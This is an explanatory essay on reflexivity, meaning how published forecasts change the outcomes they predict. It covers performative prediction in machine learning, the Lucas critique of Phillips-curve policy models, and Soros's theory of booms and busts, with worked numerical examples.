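# Reflexivity and behavioral response: how people's reactions change the outcomes that models predict

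## How a forecast can change what it predicts

Unlike a forecast of an eclipse, a newspaper's forecast of a bank run may cause the event, because depositors who read it want to withdraw their money before others do. This is an example of reflexivity, in which beliefs about a system change the system, and the changed system then changes the beliefs. The investor George Soros based a theory of financial markets on this idea. Reflexivity is a problem for anyone who builds quantitative models of prices, epidemics or the progress of a technology, because the people in these systems can see the data and forecasts and adjust their behavior. A model that assumes their behavior is fixed can fit the past closely and still fail once they react.

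The best-known illustration is a parable in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, by the sociologist Robert K. Merton (1948). It is set in 1932 at the Last National Bank, a sound institution with plenty of liquid assets. One Wednesday, a rumor spreads that the bank is insolvent. Depositors line up for their money, the lines alarm more depositors, and by the end of Thursday the bank has failed, although it would have survived for years without the rumor. The rumor need not concern the bank's assets. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2022), it is enough for people to hear that others are about to withdraw more than the bank can cope with. Merton contrasted the bank with Halley's comet, whose orbit stays the same whatever anyone predicts about its return.

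Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy is a false belief that prompts behavior that makes it true. Forecasters need a slightly wider definition, in which a forecast is self-fulfilling if it becomes more accurate because people act on it, and self-defeating if it becomes less accurate. Merton mentioned the self-defeating kind in a footnote, where he called it the "suicidal prophecy". *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives an everyday example of a self-defeating forecast. A crowd is leaving a concert, an accident has half blocked the main road, and a navigation app recommends a small country road as the fastest way home. So many drivers follow the recommendation that the country road jams.

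Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts make it unreliable to judge forecasters by whether their predictions come true. Merton complained that someone who predicts a bank's collapse will cite the collapse as proof that he was right. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, describes the same problem in testing theories, where a false prediction can pass if people's expectations fulfill it and a correct one can fail if their expectations defeat it.

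### Responses to events and responses to forecasts

Suppose a dangerous infection is spreading through a town. Some people stay home in response to events: their neighbors have died, and they would stay home even if nobody had published a projection. Others stay home because a newspaper has printed a projection of ten thousand deaths by spring, so they are responding to a forecast, before the predicted deaths.

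In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which cannot influence events, from public ones, which can. This distinction helps to tell a response to events from a response to the forecast itself. If an epidemiologist keeps her projection private and it still turns out too high because deaths frightened people into staying home, she left out a response to events, and a better model of behavior would fix the error. If the projection would have been right had she kept it private, but went wrong because it was published, she left out a response to the forecast. Adding fear of past deaths to the model would not fix this second error, because her announcement is one of the causes of the outcome.

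In a real epidemic, people's reactions to a forecast are hard to separate from their reactions to events. People react to deaths partly because deaths lead them to expect more, and officials read the case counts and the projections in the same week. Researchers can rarely tell from the final count alone which reaction changed the outcome.

Many modelers avoid the problem by publishing a conditional forecast, which states what would happen if a named condition held, for example if nobody changed their behavior. If people do change their behavior, the condition fails, so the outcome cannot show whether the forecast was right or wrong.

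### Forecasts that stay correct after publication

In a 1928 thesis, the economist Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued that economic forecasting is impossible because any forecast with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that changed the outcome. *Performative Prediction*, a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), recounts two formal replies from 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices, and Herbert Simon separately studied elections, in which voters may shift toward the predicted winner or the predicted loser.

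Let f be the published forecast and R(f) the outcome after people react to it. A fixed-point forecast, one that stays correct after publication, is a value with R(f) = f. Suppose forecasts and outcomes both lie between 0 and 1, and R is continuous, so that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. The outcome cannot be below the forecast at f = 0 or above it at f = 1, so the two must be equal at some value of f. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe this as a drawing exercise in which nobody can take a pencil from the left edge of a square to the right edge without lifting it or crossing the diagonal. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result for forecasts of many quantities at once.

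Suppose 100 cars an hour use a mountain road on a holiday when nobody publishes a forecast. A traffic service starts publishing one, and drivers stay away in proportion to it, so that when the forecast is f cars an hour, 100 − 0.6f come. If the service forecasts 100, based on past holidays, 60 drivers choose another route and 40 cars come. The correct forecast would have been 62.5, the solution to f = 100 − 0.6f.

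The service does not know the 0.6 figure, so each holiday it publishes the last count as its new forecast. Its forecasts run 100, 40, 76, 54.4, 67.4 and approach 62.5, because each error is 0.6 times the size of the one before, with the opposite sign. If drivers react twice as strongly, 100 − 1.2f cars come. A correct forecast still exists, at about 45.5, but publishing the last count leads away from it. Starting from 50, the service publishes 40, 52, 37.6 and 54.9, and the swings widen by a fifth each time. Since the number of cars cannot fall below zero, the forecasts end up alternating between 0, which brings 100 cars, and 100, which brings none. The service could do better with a more cautious rule, publishing the midpoint between its last forecast and the last count. Starting from 100, its next forecasts would be 50, 45 and then the correct value of about 45.5.

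When the slope is positive, publishing a forecast moves the outcome toward it. Suppose that when an analyst forecasts that f percent of a bank's depositors will withdraw their money, 10 + 0.8f percent do. With no forecast, 10 percent withdraw. If she publishes a forecast of 30 percent, 34 percent withdraw, and if she publishes 50 percent, 50 percent withdraw. Her forecasts would look very accurate when compared with the outcomes, even though they caused most of the withdrawals.

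A straight line like that crosses the diagonal once, but panic probably doesn't follow a straight line. Suppose 5 percent withdraw whenever the forecast is 20 or below, 95 percent withdraw whenever it is 60 or above, and the share rises steadily in between. This response is continuous and has three fixed points, at 5, 32 and 95. An analyst who published any of them would be correct, whether she forecast a quiet week at 5 or the end of the bank at 95, but the middle one is unstable. If she publishes 33 and then keeps republishing the outcome, her forecasts climb to 95, and if she starts at 31, they fall to 5. The 1954 proof shows that at least one correct forecast exists, but not which one a forecaster should publish.

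The forecaster also has to find out what R is. Palacio-Vera objects that she would need to know every equation of the economy, including how far people will believe her, since each level of belief produces a different fixed point. He divides the population into "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a jam, and "trackers", who do the same as others, like depositors in a run. In his model, people revise their expectations after each error. If there are enough hermits, the system settles, and a correct public forecast is possible wherever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster does not know how far people believe her. If nearly everyone is a tracker, whatever people believe comes about, and the forecaster's main obstacle is getting people to believe her.

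*Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) studies a forecaster whose forecast informs a policymaker's decision. She can fully correct for the policymaker's reaction if she knows exactly what it will be, but otherwise the forecast with the smallest expected error is generally biased. In the mountain road example, suppose the strength of the drivers' reaction averages 0.6 but varies from holiday to holiday with a standard deviation of 0.4. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is then 58.8 cars, even though 64.7 will come on average, because a higher forecast makes the reaction larger and less predictable. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed that for whole economies under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist at all unless it is based on a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

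Continuity can fail too. If the police close the road whenever the forecast reaches 50, then any forecast of 50 or more brings no cars, any lower one brings 100, and no single number is right. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives an efficient forecasting method that works even in such cases. Perdomo notes that the 1954 papers proved that a correct forecast exists without saying how to find it. His method learns from observed responses, chooses its forecasts partly at random and requires only that outcomes stay within a range. The forecasts match outcomes on average, but they may be useless. For example, a service could publish a little under 50 on half the holidays and a little over on the rest. The average count would be 50, as forecast, but the road would be either full or empty every time. Perdomo proves more generally that a forecast can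 pass very demanding tests of this kind and still explain none of the variation in what people do.

### Performative prediction

Machine-learning researchers took up the problem late, because banks, schools and websites keep retraining their predictive models on data that earlier models helped produce. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) begins with the example of a bank whose model rates a loan applicant as likely to default. The bank charges a higher interest rate to cover the risk, and the higher rate makes default more likely. The paper calls a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts.

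Their main device is a function, D(θ). Here θ stands for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and D(θ) is the joint distribution of people's characteristics and outcomes once an institution uses that model. Textbook statistics assumes a single fixed D. Risk(θ, D) is the average penalty for model θ's errors on data from D. A model θₛ is performatively stable if no other model has a lower risk on D(θₛ), the data that results from using θₛ. An institution that retrains on those data gets the same model back, which extends the idea of a fixed-point forecast from a single number to a whole model. A model is performatively optimal if it minimizes Risk(θ, D(θ)), which measures each model's risk on the data that would result from using it.

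A stable model and an optimal one can differ, as Perdomo and colleagues show with a biased coin. A feature X equals +1 or −1. The model puts the chance of heads at ½ + θX, while the true chance is ½ + μX + εθX, where μ is the coin's own bias and ε is the strength of the feedback. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε), and the optimal model has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). Suppose μ and ε are both 0.2 and X = +1. The stable model predicts a 75% chance of heads, and heads come up 75% of the time. The optimal model predicts 83.3%, but heads come up only 76.7% of the time, so it is overconfident. Its average squared error is still lower, 0.183 against 0.188, because its exaggerated forecast raises the chance of heads and so makes the coin easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning, and a forecaster rewarded only for accuracy has a reason to do it.

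Retraining over and over is the traffic service's habit of republishing the last count, on a larger scale. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β. In this general setting:

- ε is the sensitivity of the population. If the parameters move by one unit, the distribution of the data moves by at most ε, measured by how much probability has to shift and how far.
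- γ is the least curvature of the penalty, in other words how sharply the penalty rises as the parameters leave their best value.
- β is the smoothness of the penalty, a cap on how fast its slope changes when the data or the parameters change.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For the traffic service, ε is the strength of the drivers' reaction. With squared error as the penalty, γ and β are equal, so the threshold for ε is 1. At or above the threshold, retraining can fail to converge. That is why it settled at a reaction strength of 0.6 but not at 1.2.

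The basic framework assumes that a population has no memory, so it responds to a model the same way no matter how often it has encountered it. But drivers whom the service has misled on three holidays in a row will presumably start ignoring it, which changes the response function. Researchers have since extended the framework to populations with memory.

Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that just past the threshold, finding a stable model is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a task for which there is probably no fast general method. Farina and Perdomo (2026) show in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that an institution can avoid this difficulty by choosing at random among the successive models of any "no-regret" algorithm, because the resulting mixture is stable however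 people respond. A no-regret algorithm is one whose average penalty ends up no worse than that of the best single model in hindsight.

### Why modelers begin with fixed behavior

This mathematics is of little use to someone who has not thought to include a reaction. Critics most often accuse outside modelers of this omission. These modelers bring quantitative methods from one field, often physics or mathematics, to another. Someone who has spent years studying orbits or heat flow has learned that a constant measured last year will hold next year, whatever she publishes in between. She fits a curve to past data and extends it, which works in her own field.

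Modelers have good reasons, besides habit, to leave people's reactions out of a model. Records of epidemics and markets contain many outcomes but hardly any information about how people react to forecasts, because each forecast is made once and nobody sees what would have happened without it. Guessing the reaction can do more harm than leaving it out. A fixed-behavior model also estimates what people would face if they did nothing, which they often need to know to decide whether to act. Modelers and their readers go wrong when they treat that estimate as a forecast of what will happen.

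Other fields share the physicists' habit. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner observe that until recently the theoretical foundations of statistics and machine learning left out any feedback from the model to the data, although economists had been writing about it for decades. Economists were also slow to account for it in their own work. Morgenstern had stated the problem in 1928, but nearly fifty years later Robert Lucas still found reason to criticize his profession for neglecting a version of it, a criticism now called the Lucas critique.

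## The Phillips curve and the Lucas critique

Lucas criticized the way economists were using a relation between unemployment and pay that had looked stable for almost a century. Phillips (1958), in *The Relation between Unemployment and the Rate of Change of Money Wage Rates*, reasoned that employers bid wages up quickly when few people are out of work, while workers resist pay cuts even when many are. Wages should therefore rise fast at low unemployment and fall only slowly at high unemployment. He sorted the years from 1861 to 1913 in Britain into six groups by unemployment rate, averaged each group and fitted a curve to the averages:

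w = 9.638/u^1.394 − 0.900

Here w is the yearly percentage change in wages and u is the percentage of workers without a job. At 2 percent unemployment the curve gives wage growth of about 2.8 percent a year, and at about 5.5 percent wages stop rising. Humphrey (1986) notes that data from 1948 to 1957 also lay close to the curve, although Phillips had fitted it to data from before the First World War.

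Phillips did not expect the relation to hold every year. If import prices rise fast enough, workers win cost-of-living raises beyond what competition between employers would have given them. He put the threshold for import price growth at 13 percent a year, assuming that imports make up a fifth of national income, productivity grows by 2 percent a year and wages grow by 3 percent. In 1862, after the American Civil War broke out, import prices rose by 12.5 percent, and British wages rose by more than unemployment could explain.

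In 1960, Samuelson and Solow redrew the curve for the United States in *Analytical Aspects of Anti-Inflation Policy*, using price inflation in place of wage growth. They estimated that holding unemployment to 3 percent might require prices to rise by 4 to 5 percent a year (quoted in the blog post *Historical Revision and the alleged “myth” of an exploitable Phillips Curve*). Many economists came to read the curve as a menu from which a government could choose. Historians disagree about how much the paper influenced policy. Hall and Hart (2012), in *The Samuelson-Solow Phillips curve and the great inflation*, argue that it helped create the conditions for the inflation that followed, even though Samuelson and Solow had pointed out that the curve could shift. Forder (2010), in *Economists on Samuelson and Solow on the Phillips curve*, reviewed what economists wrote about the paper during the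 1960s and found that they did not read it as a case for inflationary policy.

### The missing expectations

In the late 1960s, Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps argued that the trade-off between inflation and unemployment would vanish if a government tried to exploit it. Workers and employers care about what a wage will buy, so they add the inflation they expect to the raise they would otherwise have agreed on. If prices then rise faster than expected, labor becomes cheaper, so employers hire more people. This lasts only until workers and employers account for the higher inflation in the next round of wage bargaining.

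Let π be the inflation rate and πᵉ the rate that people expect, both in percent, and suppose that unemployment follows

u = 6 − 0.5(π − πᵉ)

Suppose unemployment is u = 6 − 0.5(π − πᵉ), where π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expect, all in percent. For many years inflation has moved between 0 and 4 percent, and people have always expected 2. An economist who plots the data finds that every year lies exactly on the line u = 7 − 0.5π. She extends the line and tells the government that 6 percent inflation will lower unemployment to 4 percent. In the first year of the new policy she is right, because people still expect 2 percent inflation. But as prices keep rising by 6 percent every year, people come to expect it, and unemployment returns to 6 − 0.5(6 − 6) = 6 percent, the same as when inflation was 2 percent, while prices rise three times as fast.

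Her mistake was to treat the 7 as a fixed property of the economy. It equals 6 + 0.5πᵉ, so it changes with expected inflation and rises to 9 when people expect 6 percent. The 6 and the 0.5 are structural parameters in this example, which means they stay the same when policy or expectations change. To hold unemployment at 4 percent, the government has to keep inflation four points above whatever people expect. If people expect last year's rate, inflation has to be 6, 10, 14 and 18 percent in successive years.

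The people in this example respond to events because they learn from the prices they pay. If the government had announced its 6 percent target in advance and people had believed it, the country might not have had even one year of low unemployment.

In the 1970s, American inflation and unemployment rose together. Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues (2015) report in *Criticizing the Lucas Critique* that inflation peaked at 12 percent in December 1974 and at more than 14 percent in March 1980, while unemployment reached 9 percent in 1975. The Phillips curve, which had fitted the data well until the end of the 1960s, seemed to have disappeared.

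Lucas wrote his paper before most of this happened. According to *Reacting to the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzón-Fuchs and colleagues, 2017), he presented it in April 1973, six months before the first oil shock, at a conference whose organizer had asked him to survey the evidence on the Phillips curve. The version he published in 1976 is essentially the same.

### Lucas's argument

Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), began with the general form of the large forecasting models of his day:

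yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ)

Here yₜ is the state of the economy in period t, including output, prices and employment, xₜ is the set of exogenous variables, including policy, and εₜ stands for random shocks. Economists estimated the parameters θ, such as the share of extra income that consumers spend, from past data. To evaluate a policy, they put a different future path of x into the equation, kept θ the same and compared the results.

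Lucas objected that θ summarizes people's decisions, which depend on what they expect. A consumer decides how much to spend partly by guessing her future income, and a firm decides whether to buy a machine partly by guessing future taxes. They base these guesses on how x behaves, and a new policy changes how x behaves. So Lucas described a policy as a rule instead of a path:

xₜ = G(yₜ, λ, ηₜ)

Here λ stands for the settings of the rule and ηₜ for random departures from it. The rest of the economy then follows

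yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ(λ), εₜ)

A change in λ now changes θ as well as x, but the standard simulations included only the change in x. In the unemployment example, λ is the inflation rate that the government aims for. Once people have learned it, the intercept of the economist's line is θ(λ) = 6 + 0.5λ.

Lucas called the models' success in short-term forecasting remarkable and expected it to continue. As long as the policy rule stays the same, θ(λ) does too, so a modeler who doesn't know why θ has its value can forecast as well as one who does. Lucas therefore argued that a good forecasting record is no evidence of how well a model can evaluate a new policy.

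He also thought forecasters did not treat θ as fixed. If θ were fixed, more data would always improve the estimates, yet forecasters rarely used the figures for 1929 to 1946. They refitted their equations frequently, and when an equation had forecast too high for several quarters, they lowered its intercept by the average error. Lucas compared this practice to a model by Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott in which θ takes a small random step each period. If each quarterly step has a standard deviation of 0.1, a forecaster who knows today's θ can predict next quarter's with a standard error of only 0.1. For a prediction 100 quarters ahead, the standard error is 1, and it grows without limit as the horizon lengthens. A model like this can give excellent forecasts for next quarter and still be useless for comparing two policies over 25 years.

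### Three examples

Lucas's first example concerns consumption. In Friedman's theory, people spend a fixed share of their permanent income, the steady income they can expect in the long run. They cannot observe it directly, so they estimate it from past income. John Muth had shown that when income combines lasting changes with temporary ones, the best estimate is a weighted average of past incomes in which older years count for less. An econometrician who relates spending to past income will find these weights and predict spending well.

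Now suppose the government announces a permanent supplement of $1,000 a year. Consumers who spend 90 percent of permanent income immediately raise their spending by $900. The econometrician's equation treats the supplement like any other rise in income, which might not last. If consumers discount next year's income by 5 percent and each past year counts for 60 percent as much as the year after it, the equation predicts a rise of only $387 in the first year and $592 in the second. This error fades with time, but Lucas shows that others do not. If the supplement grows at a constant rate, the forecast stays wrong by a fixed proportion. If the supplement varies randomly around zero, the equation predicts average spending correctly but is permanently wrong about how much spending varies.

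For investment, Lucas took up estimates by Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson of how taxes affect purchases of equipment. They had treated each tax change as permanent. But governments often want an investment tax credit to fight recessions, which works because firms expect it to end and hurry to buy while it lasts. Lucas supposed that the credit switches on and off at random. If it is off this year, it is on next year with probability q, and if it is on, it stays on with probability p. The extra capital that firms want when the credit switches on is then proportional to

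1 + r + (q − p)(1 − δ)

where r is the cost of capital and δ the rate at which equipment wears out. With Hall and Jorgenson's figures of r = 0.14 and δ = 0.15, a rare but permanent credit (q = 0, p = 1) gives 0.29. A frequent credit that never lasts beyond a year (q = 1, p = 0) gives 1.99, about seven times as much. In a more realistic case, where the credit is off for five years on average and then on for one, the effect is about 4.5 times the permanent one. Lucas admitted that these ratios are probably too high, because he let firms adjust their capital fully within a year, but he still expected the true effect to be several times the standard estimate.

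Lucas's version of the Phillips curve goes further than Friedman and Phelps's objection. A producer who sees the price of her own good rise does not immediately know whether demand for it has grown or all prices are rising. She should produce more only if demand for her good has grown. Let τ² be the variance of relative prices and σ² the variance of the general price level around what people expected. She attributes a share τ²/(τ² + σ²) of any unexpected price change to her own market and responds only to that share. If the variances are equal, the share is one half. If erratic policy then triples σ², the share falls to one quarter, and unexpected inflation raises output only half as much as before. So even the 0.5 in the unemployment example might depend on policy.

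The same model explains why simulations had misled economists about the long run. Results from the major forecasting models had uniformly contradicted Friedman and Phelps's claim that permanent inflation leaves unemployment unchanged. Suppose that a fraction ρ of this year's inflation carries over into next year. An econometrician will find that output rises by c for each point of inflation this year and falls by ρc for each point last year, because people already expected the inflation that carried over. To simulate permanently higher inflation, she would normally add the two effects, which gives a long-run gain of c(1 − ρ) per point. In Lucas's model the true gain is zero, so such simulations could not settle whether Friedman and Phelps were right.

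Lucas still thought that economists could evaluate policies if the government followed a stable rule that people understood. The modeler can then assume rational expectations, Muth's term for people expecting what the model itself predicts, as in a fixed-point forecast. Lucas saw no hope of evaluating arbitrary, unannounced decisions, and he concluded that policymakers who want to forecast citizens' responses "must take the latter into their confidence". Taylor (2013), in *The Lucas Critique and Monetary Policy*, calls the paper constructive for this reason, but says it gave many monetary economists the impression of a "mission impossible".

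### The Keynesian replies

Lucas was criticizing the Keynesian econometricians, who had built the large models and used them to advise governments. Goutsmedt and colleagues show that these econometricians disputed his critique for years, although many textbook histories treat his paper as a logical refutation that defeated them. They mostly accepted his logic but doubted that the effect was large. Franco Modigliani did not object in principle to the idea that policy can change the structure of an economy. Edmond Malinvaud also granted the point, but he thought that people pay attention to a policy change only when it affects them directly, and that Lucas's small models showed the effect was possible without testing for it.

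The Keynesians had another explanation for the 1970s, which was that oil and food prices had jumped and their models had hardly any energy or farm sector. Lawrence Klein, who had pioneered such models, ran simulations on one built at the Wharton School. A change in taxes or government spending produced the usual trade-off, but a jump in food or fuel prices raised inflation and unemployment together. Otto Eckstein tried several shocks in the model of his firm, Data Resources, including looser monetary policy, a weaker dollar and higher farm prices. Only the energy crisis reproduced both the inflation and the unemployment of the period. Phillips himself had excluded years of soaring import prices from the start.

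These simulations show that an oil shock could have caused stagflation even if nobody changed how they formed expectations. But Klein and Eckstein built the assumption of unchanged behavior into their models, so the simulations cannot test whether it was true. To test it, economists had to look for shifts in the parameters.

### Tests of parameter stability

Economists can test Lucas's claim by fitting an equation to data from before a policy change and checking whether its parameters shift afterward. A shift alone would not prove him right, since parameters can also shift because technology has changed, as he acknowledged, or because the equation omits an important variable, such as the price of oil.

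Alan Blinder tested a Phillips curve in which inflation depends on unemployment and on inflation in earlier quarters, which stands in for expected inflation. If policy had changed how people form expectations, the weights on past inflation should have changed too. In a version published in 1988, he estimated simple equations of inflation on its own past values, using American data from 1955 to 1987, and found no statistically significant shift in the weights. But an equation that includes past inflation already allows for people learning to expect more inflation after living through it, which was Friedman and Phelps's main point. Stanley Fischer, another Keynesian, agreed that the old curve had needed a term for expectations, and noted that one of the major models had added it in 1974. Blinder's result is therefore evidence against Lucas's further claim that people change how they form expectations,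 but it doesn't support the stable trade-off between inflation and unemployment in the original Phillips curve.

Robert Gordon and Stephen King first checked whether policy had changed. They fitted one equation to the growth of the money supply and another to inflation, both for 1954 to 1980, and used a Chow test, which checks whether a relation differs before and after a given date. They found a break in money growth at the start of 1967 and none in inflation. Policy seems to have changed without changing the parameters of the inflation equation. However, when they ended the sample in 1972, the break in money growth was no longer significant, so the public may also have taken years to notice it.

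Paul Volcker's campaign against inflation offered a clearer case. He became chairman of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, in August 1979, and that October the Fed announced that it would target the money supply, and tightened policy sharply. Blanchard (1984), in *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*, re-estimated the Phillips curve that Data Resources had used in 1978, adding one later year at a time. Its coefficients hardly moved, at least until 1982. He did the same for an equation in the Federal Reserve's model that linked long-term interest rates to short-term ones, and this one shifted substantially. One explanation is that bond traders lose money at once if they misjudge the central bank, while wages change slowly. Blanchard left open whether people setting wages had kept their old way of forming expectations or whether expectations had never mattered much for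 wages. John Taylor ran a similar test in the same year and found a shift in the Phillips curve, but his sample was so small that he was inclined to disregard the result.

The economic losses from Volcker's policy gave economists another test of the critique. In the unemployment example, suppose inflation has been 6 percent and the government announces that it will lower it to 2, then does so. Unemployment rises to 8 percent for a year if people expect last year's inflation to continue, but stays at 6 percent if they believe the announcement. The Keynesians' fixed-parameter models implied that lowering inflation would greatly reduce output, and Gordon and King estimated the loss at about 4.3 percent of a year's output for each percentage point. George Perry, Eckstein and Benjamin Friedman later examined the disinflation and found that the ratio of lost output to the fall in inflation was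 about what economists had estimated in the late 1970s. This is probably the best evidence on the Keynesian side, because the estimates came before the outcome.

Bennett McCallum replied that Lucas's argument requires people to believe in the new policy. If they doubted that the Federal Reserve would persist, they had no reason to change their expectations quickly, and Lucas would have predicted that disinflation would cause large losses of output and jobs. McCallum may well be right about 1979, since the public had lived through a decade of high inflation. But the defense is convincing only if economists can measure credibility without looking at the size of those losses. Otherwise they can use the losses to infer whether people believed in the policy, and no result would count against the critique.

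Lucas and his allies, who became known as the new classical economists, also had evidence. When Fischer wrote that the critique had triumphed without detailed empirical support, Lucas answered in a letter that there was "a mountain of evidence". Fischer called it a set of examples. Many of the studies Lucas had in mind tested whether permanent inflation affects output, which is related to the critique but doesn't measure how far a policy shifts a particular parameter. Paul Anderson of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis came closer to measuring this. He simulated policy changes in models where people adjusted their forecasting rules, to find out whether the adjustment would change the results enough to matter. His simulations show how large the effect would be if people had rational expectations, but they don't test whether people have them.

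### Are deep parameters any safer?

Many economists concluded that they should build models on "deep parameters", which describe tastes, technology and resource limits. A central bank can change how much inflation people expect, but presumably not how much they value leisure. In these models, people choose the best plan for their circumstances, and when the policy rule changes, the modeler works out their new plans instead of extrapolating from their old behavior.

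Glasner (2015) argues in *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* that new classical models are just as vulnerable to the critique as the models they replaced. To estimate the models' parameters, economists have to assume that the economy was in equilibrium, meaning that everyone's plans were optimal and compatible with everyone else's. If the economy was close to equilibrium when they collected the data but is far from it in the forecast period, as in a financial crisis, the estimates no longer apply. A reader commented that even tastes and technology respond to policy, since advertising changes what people want and research spending changes what firms can make.

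Many modern models assume that each firm has a fixed chance of changing its prices in any given quarter. Goutsmedt and colleagues note that critics keep attacking this assumption for the reason Lucas gave. A restaurant that prints a new menu once a year when inflation is 2 percent is unlikely to wait that long when inflation is 50 percent. The chance of a price change therefore depends on inflation, and so on monetary policy.

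Glasner's argument refutes the claim that some models are immune to the Lucas critique, but it does not show that all models are equally bad. A model in which people revise their expectations should still do better when a policy works mainly through expectations. Lucas did not always claim immunity. In 1979, he and Thomas Sargent wrote that whether a particular model is structural is "an empirical, not a theoretical" question. Two years later, he repeated that economists must defend the stability of tastes and technology with evidence, and that the defense would probably differ between applications.

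Lucas and the Keynesians agreed on this point more than their quarrel suggests. Lucas had shown that extrapolation fails when the numbers in an equation depend on what people expect and the change under study alters those expectations. His argument does not determine how far the numbers will move. Blinder compared the critique to other statistical problems that econometricians routinely face, each of which can ruin one study and hardly matter in the next. When economists applied the critique to epidemic models in 2020, they too had to find out how much people's behavior had changed.

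## Soros's theory of booms and busts, and attempts to measure feedback in prices

Lucas thought that economists could evaluate a policy once people understood it and came to expect what the model predicts. George Soros doubts that people in financial markets ever reach that point. The philosopher Karl Popper tutored him when he was a student in London in the late 1950s. Popper held that nobody can know a scientific law for certain, while the economic theory Soros was studying assumed perfect knowledge. Soros sided with Popper. He went on to become a hedge fund manager and published his own theory in *The Alchemy of Finance* in 1987. He restated it in 2013 in an essay for a special issue of the *Journal of Economic Methodology* on reflexivity.

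The theory begins with what Soros calls fallibility, the idea that people who take part in a situation always have an incomplete or distorted view of it. They act on this view, and so change the situation. *The Soros Lectures* (2010) gives the example of drug addicts, who become criminals because a government treats them as criminals.

Soros distinguishes two functions of thinking. In the cognitive function, people try to understand the world. In the manipulative function, they try to change it to their advantage. When people do both at once, their views affect the facts they are trying to understand, so they have no independent facts to check those views against. "It is raining" is true or false whatever anyone believes, but "This is a revolutionary moment" may become true if enough people believe it and go out into the streets.

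### A boom and bust, stage by stage

Most theories treat a share price as an estimate of a company's fundamentals, such as its earnings, but Soros argues that a wrong price can also change those fundamentals. For instance, a company can raise its earnings per share for a while by issuing shares at an inflated price. American conglomerates, companies that own many unrelated businesses, did this in the 1960s by buying other firms with their own expensive shares.

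Suppose a conglomerate has 1 million shares and earns $1 million a year, or $1 a share. Investors expect it to grow fast, so they pay $30 a share, which is 30 times earnings. The conglomerate then buys a slow-growing firm that also earns $1 million a year but sells for only 10 times earnings, or $10 million, and pays with 333,333 new shares. It now earns $2 million on 1,333,333 shares, or $1.50 a share. Earnings per share have grown by 50 percent, although neither business has improved. If investors still pay 30 times earnings, the share price rises to $45. The next year the conglomerate buys firms that together earn $2 million, pays $20 million in shares at the new price, and reports $2.25 a share. At 30 times earnings, the share price reaches $67.50.

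If the conglomerate sells for m times earnings and doubles its total earnings by buying firms that sell for k times earnings, its earnings per share are multiplied by

2 / (1 + k/m)

With m = 30 and k = 10, this is 1.5. If investors had valued the conglomerate at only 10 times earnings, it would be 1, and the same purchases would have produced no growth per share. Investors who expected growth were therefore right, but if everyone had expected no growth, they would have been right too.

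Soros says that every bubble combines a real trend with a misconception about it. Here the trend is the growth in earnings per share, and the misconception is that this growth does not depend on the share price. He marks the course of a typical boom and bust with the letters A to I:

- **A to B:** Earnings per share are growing, but investors have not noticed yet.
- **B to C:** They notice and bid up the price, so the conglomerate can buy the next firm with fewer shares.
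- **C to D:** A bad quarter or a failed takeover tests their confidence, and the boom may end here.
- **D to E:** If it survives, investors become so convinced that a setback in earnings no longer worries them.
- **E to F:** Expectations outrun anything the conglomerate can deliver. To keep up its growth, it has to buy twice as much every year. It bought firms earning $1 million in the first year, and in the tenth it would need firms earning $512 million.
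- **F to G:** Investors recognize the misconception but keep buying. Soros quotes Chuck Prince, the head of Citigroup, on the period before the 2008 crisis: "As long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance."
- **G to H:** The trend turns down and the price crashes.
- **H to I:** Pessimism has gone too far, earnings stabilize and the price recovers a little.

If the example ends after the second purchase and investors decide the conglomerate is worth only 10 times earnings, the price falls from $67.50 to $22.50. New purchases no longer add to earnings per share, which seems to prove the pessimists right. But earnings per share stay at $2.25, so the boom has permanently changed the number investors were watching. Total profits are $4 million, the same as the businesses would have earned separately. The original shareholders gained at the expense of people who sold their firms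 for overpriced shares, including those who accepted shares at $45 and have lost half their money.

In a real estate boom, which Soros considers the simplest case, beliefs affect more than how profits are divided. Lenders assume that their lending doesn't affect property values, but cheap credit raises prices and reduces defaults, so the loans look safe and banks relax their standards. Something similar happened before the international banking crisis of 1982. Banks judged countries like Brazil by their ratios of debt to national income and debt payments to exports. Heavy lending in the 1970s improved these ratios, which attracted more lending until Volcker raised American interest rates. Soros expects busts to be faster than booms, partly because investors who have borrowed must sell when prices fall.

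### How Soros differs from Lucas

In a rational-expectations model, people make only random mistakes, and their expectations settle at an equilibrium. Soros calls this an extreme case of negative feedback, his term for a process that brings people's views and the facts closer together. In positive feedback, views and facts move further apart, though each can seem to confirm the other for years. The conglomerate's shareholders see their forecasts come true every year while the growth they are counting on becomes harder to sustain. Soros also thinks behavioral economists study only half of the process, because they explain how biased investors misprice shares but not how the wrong prices affect the companies.

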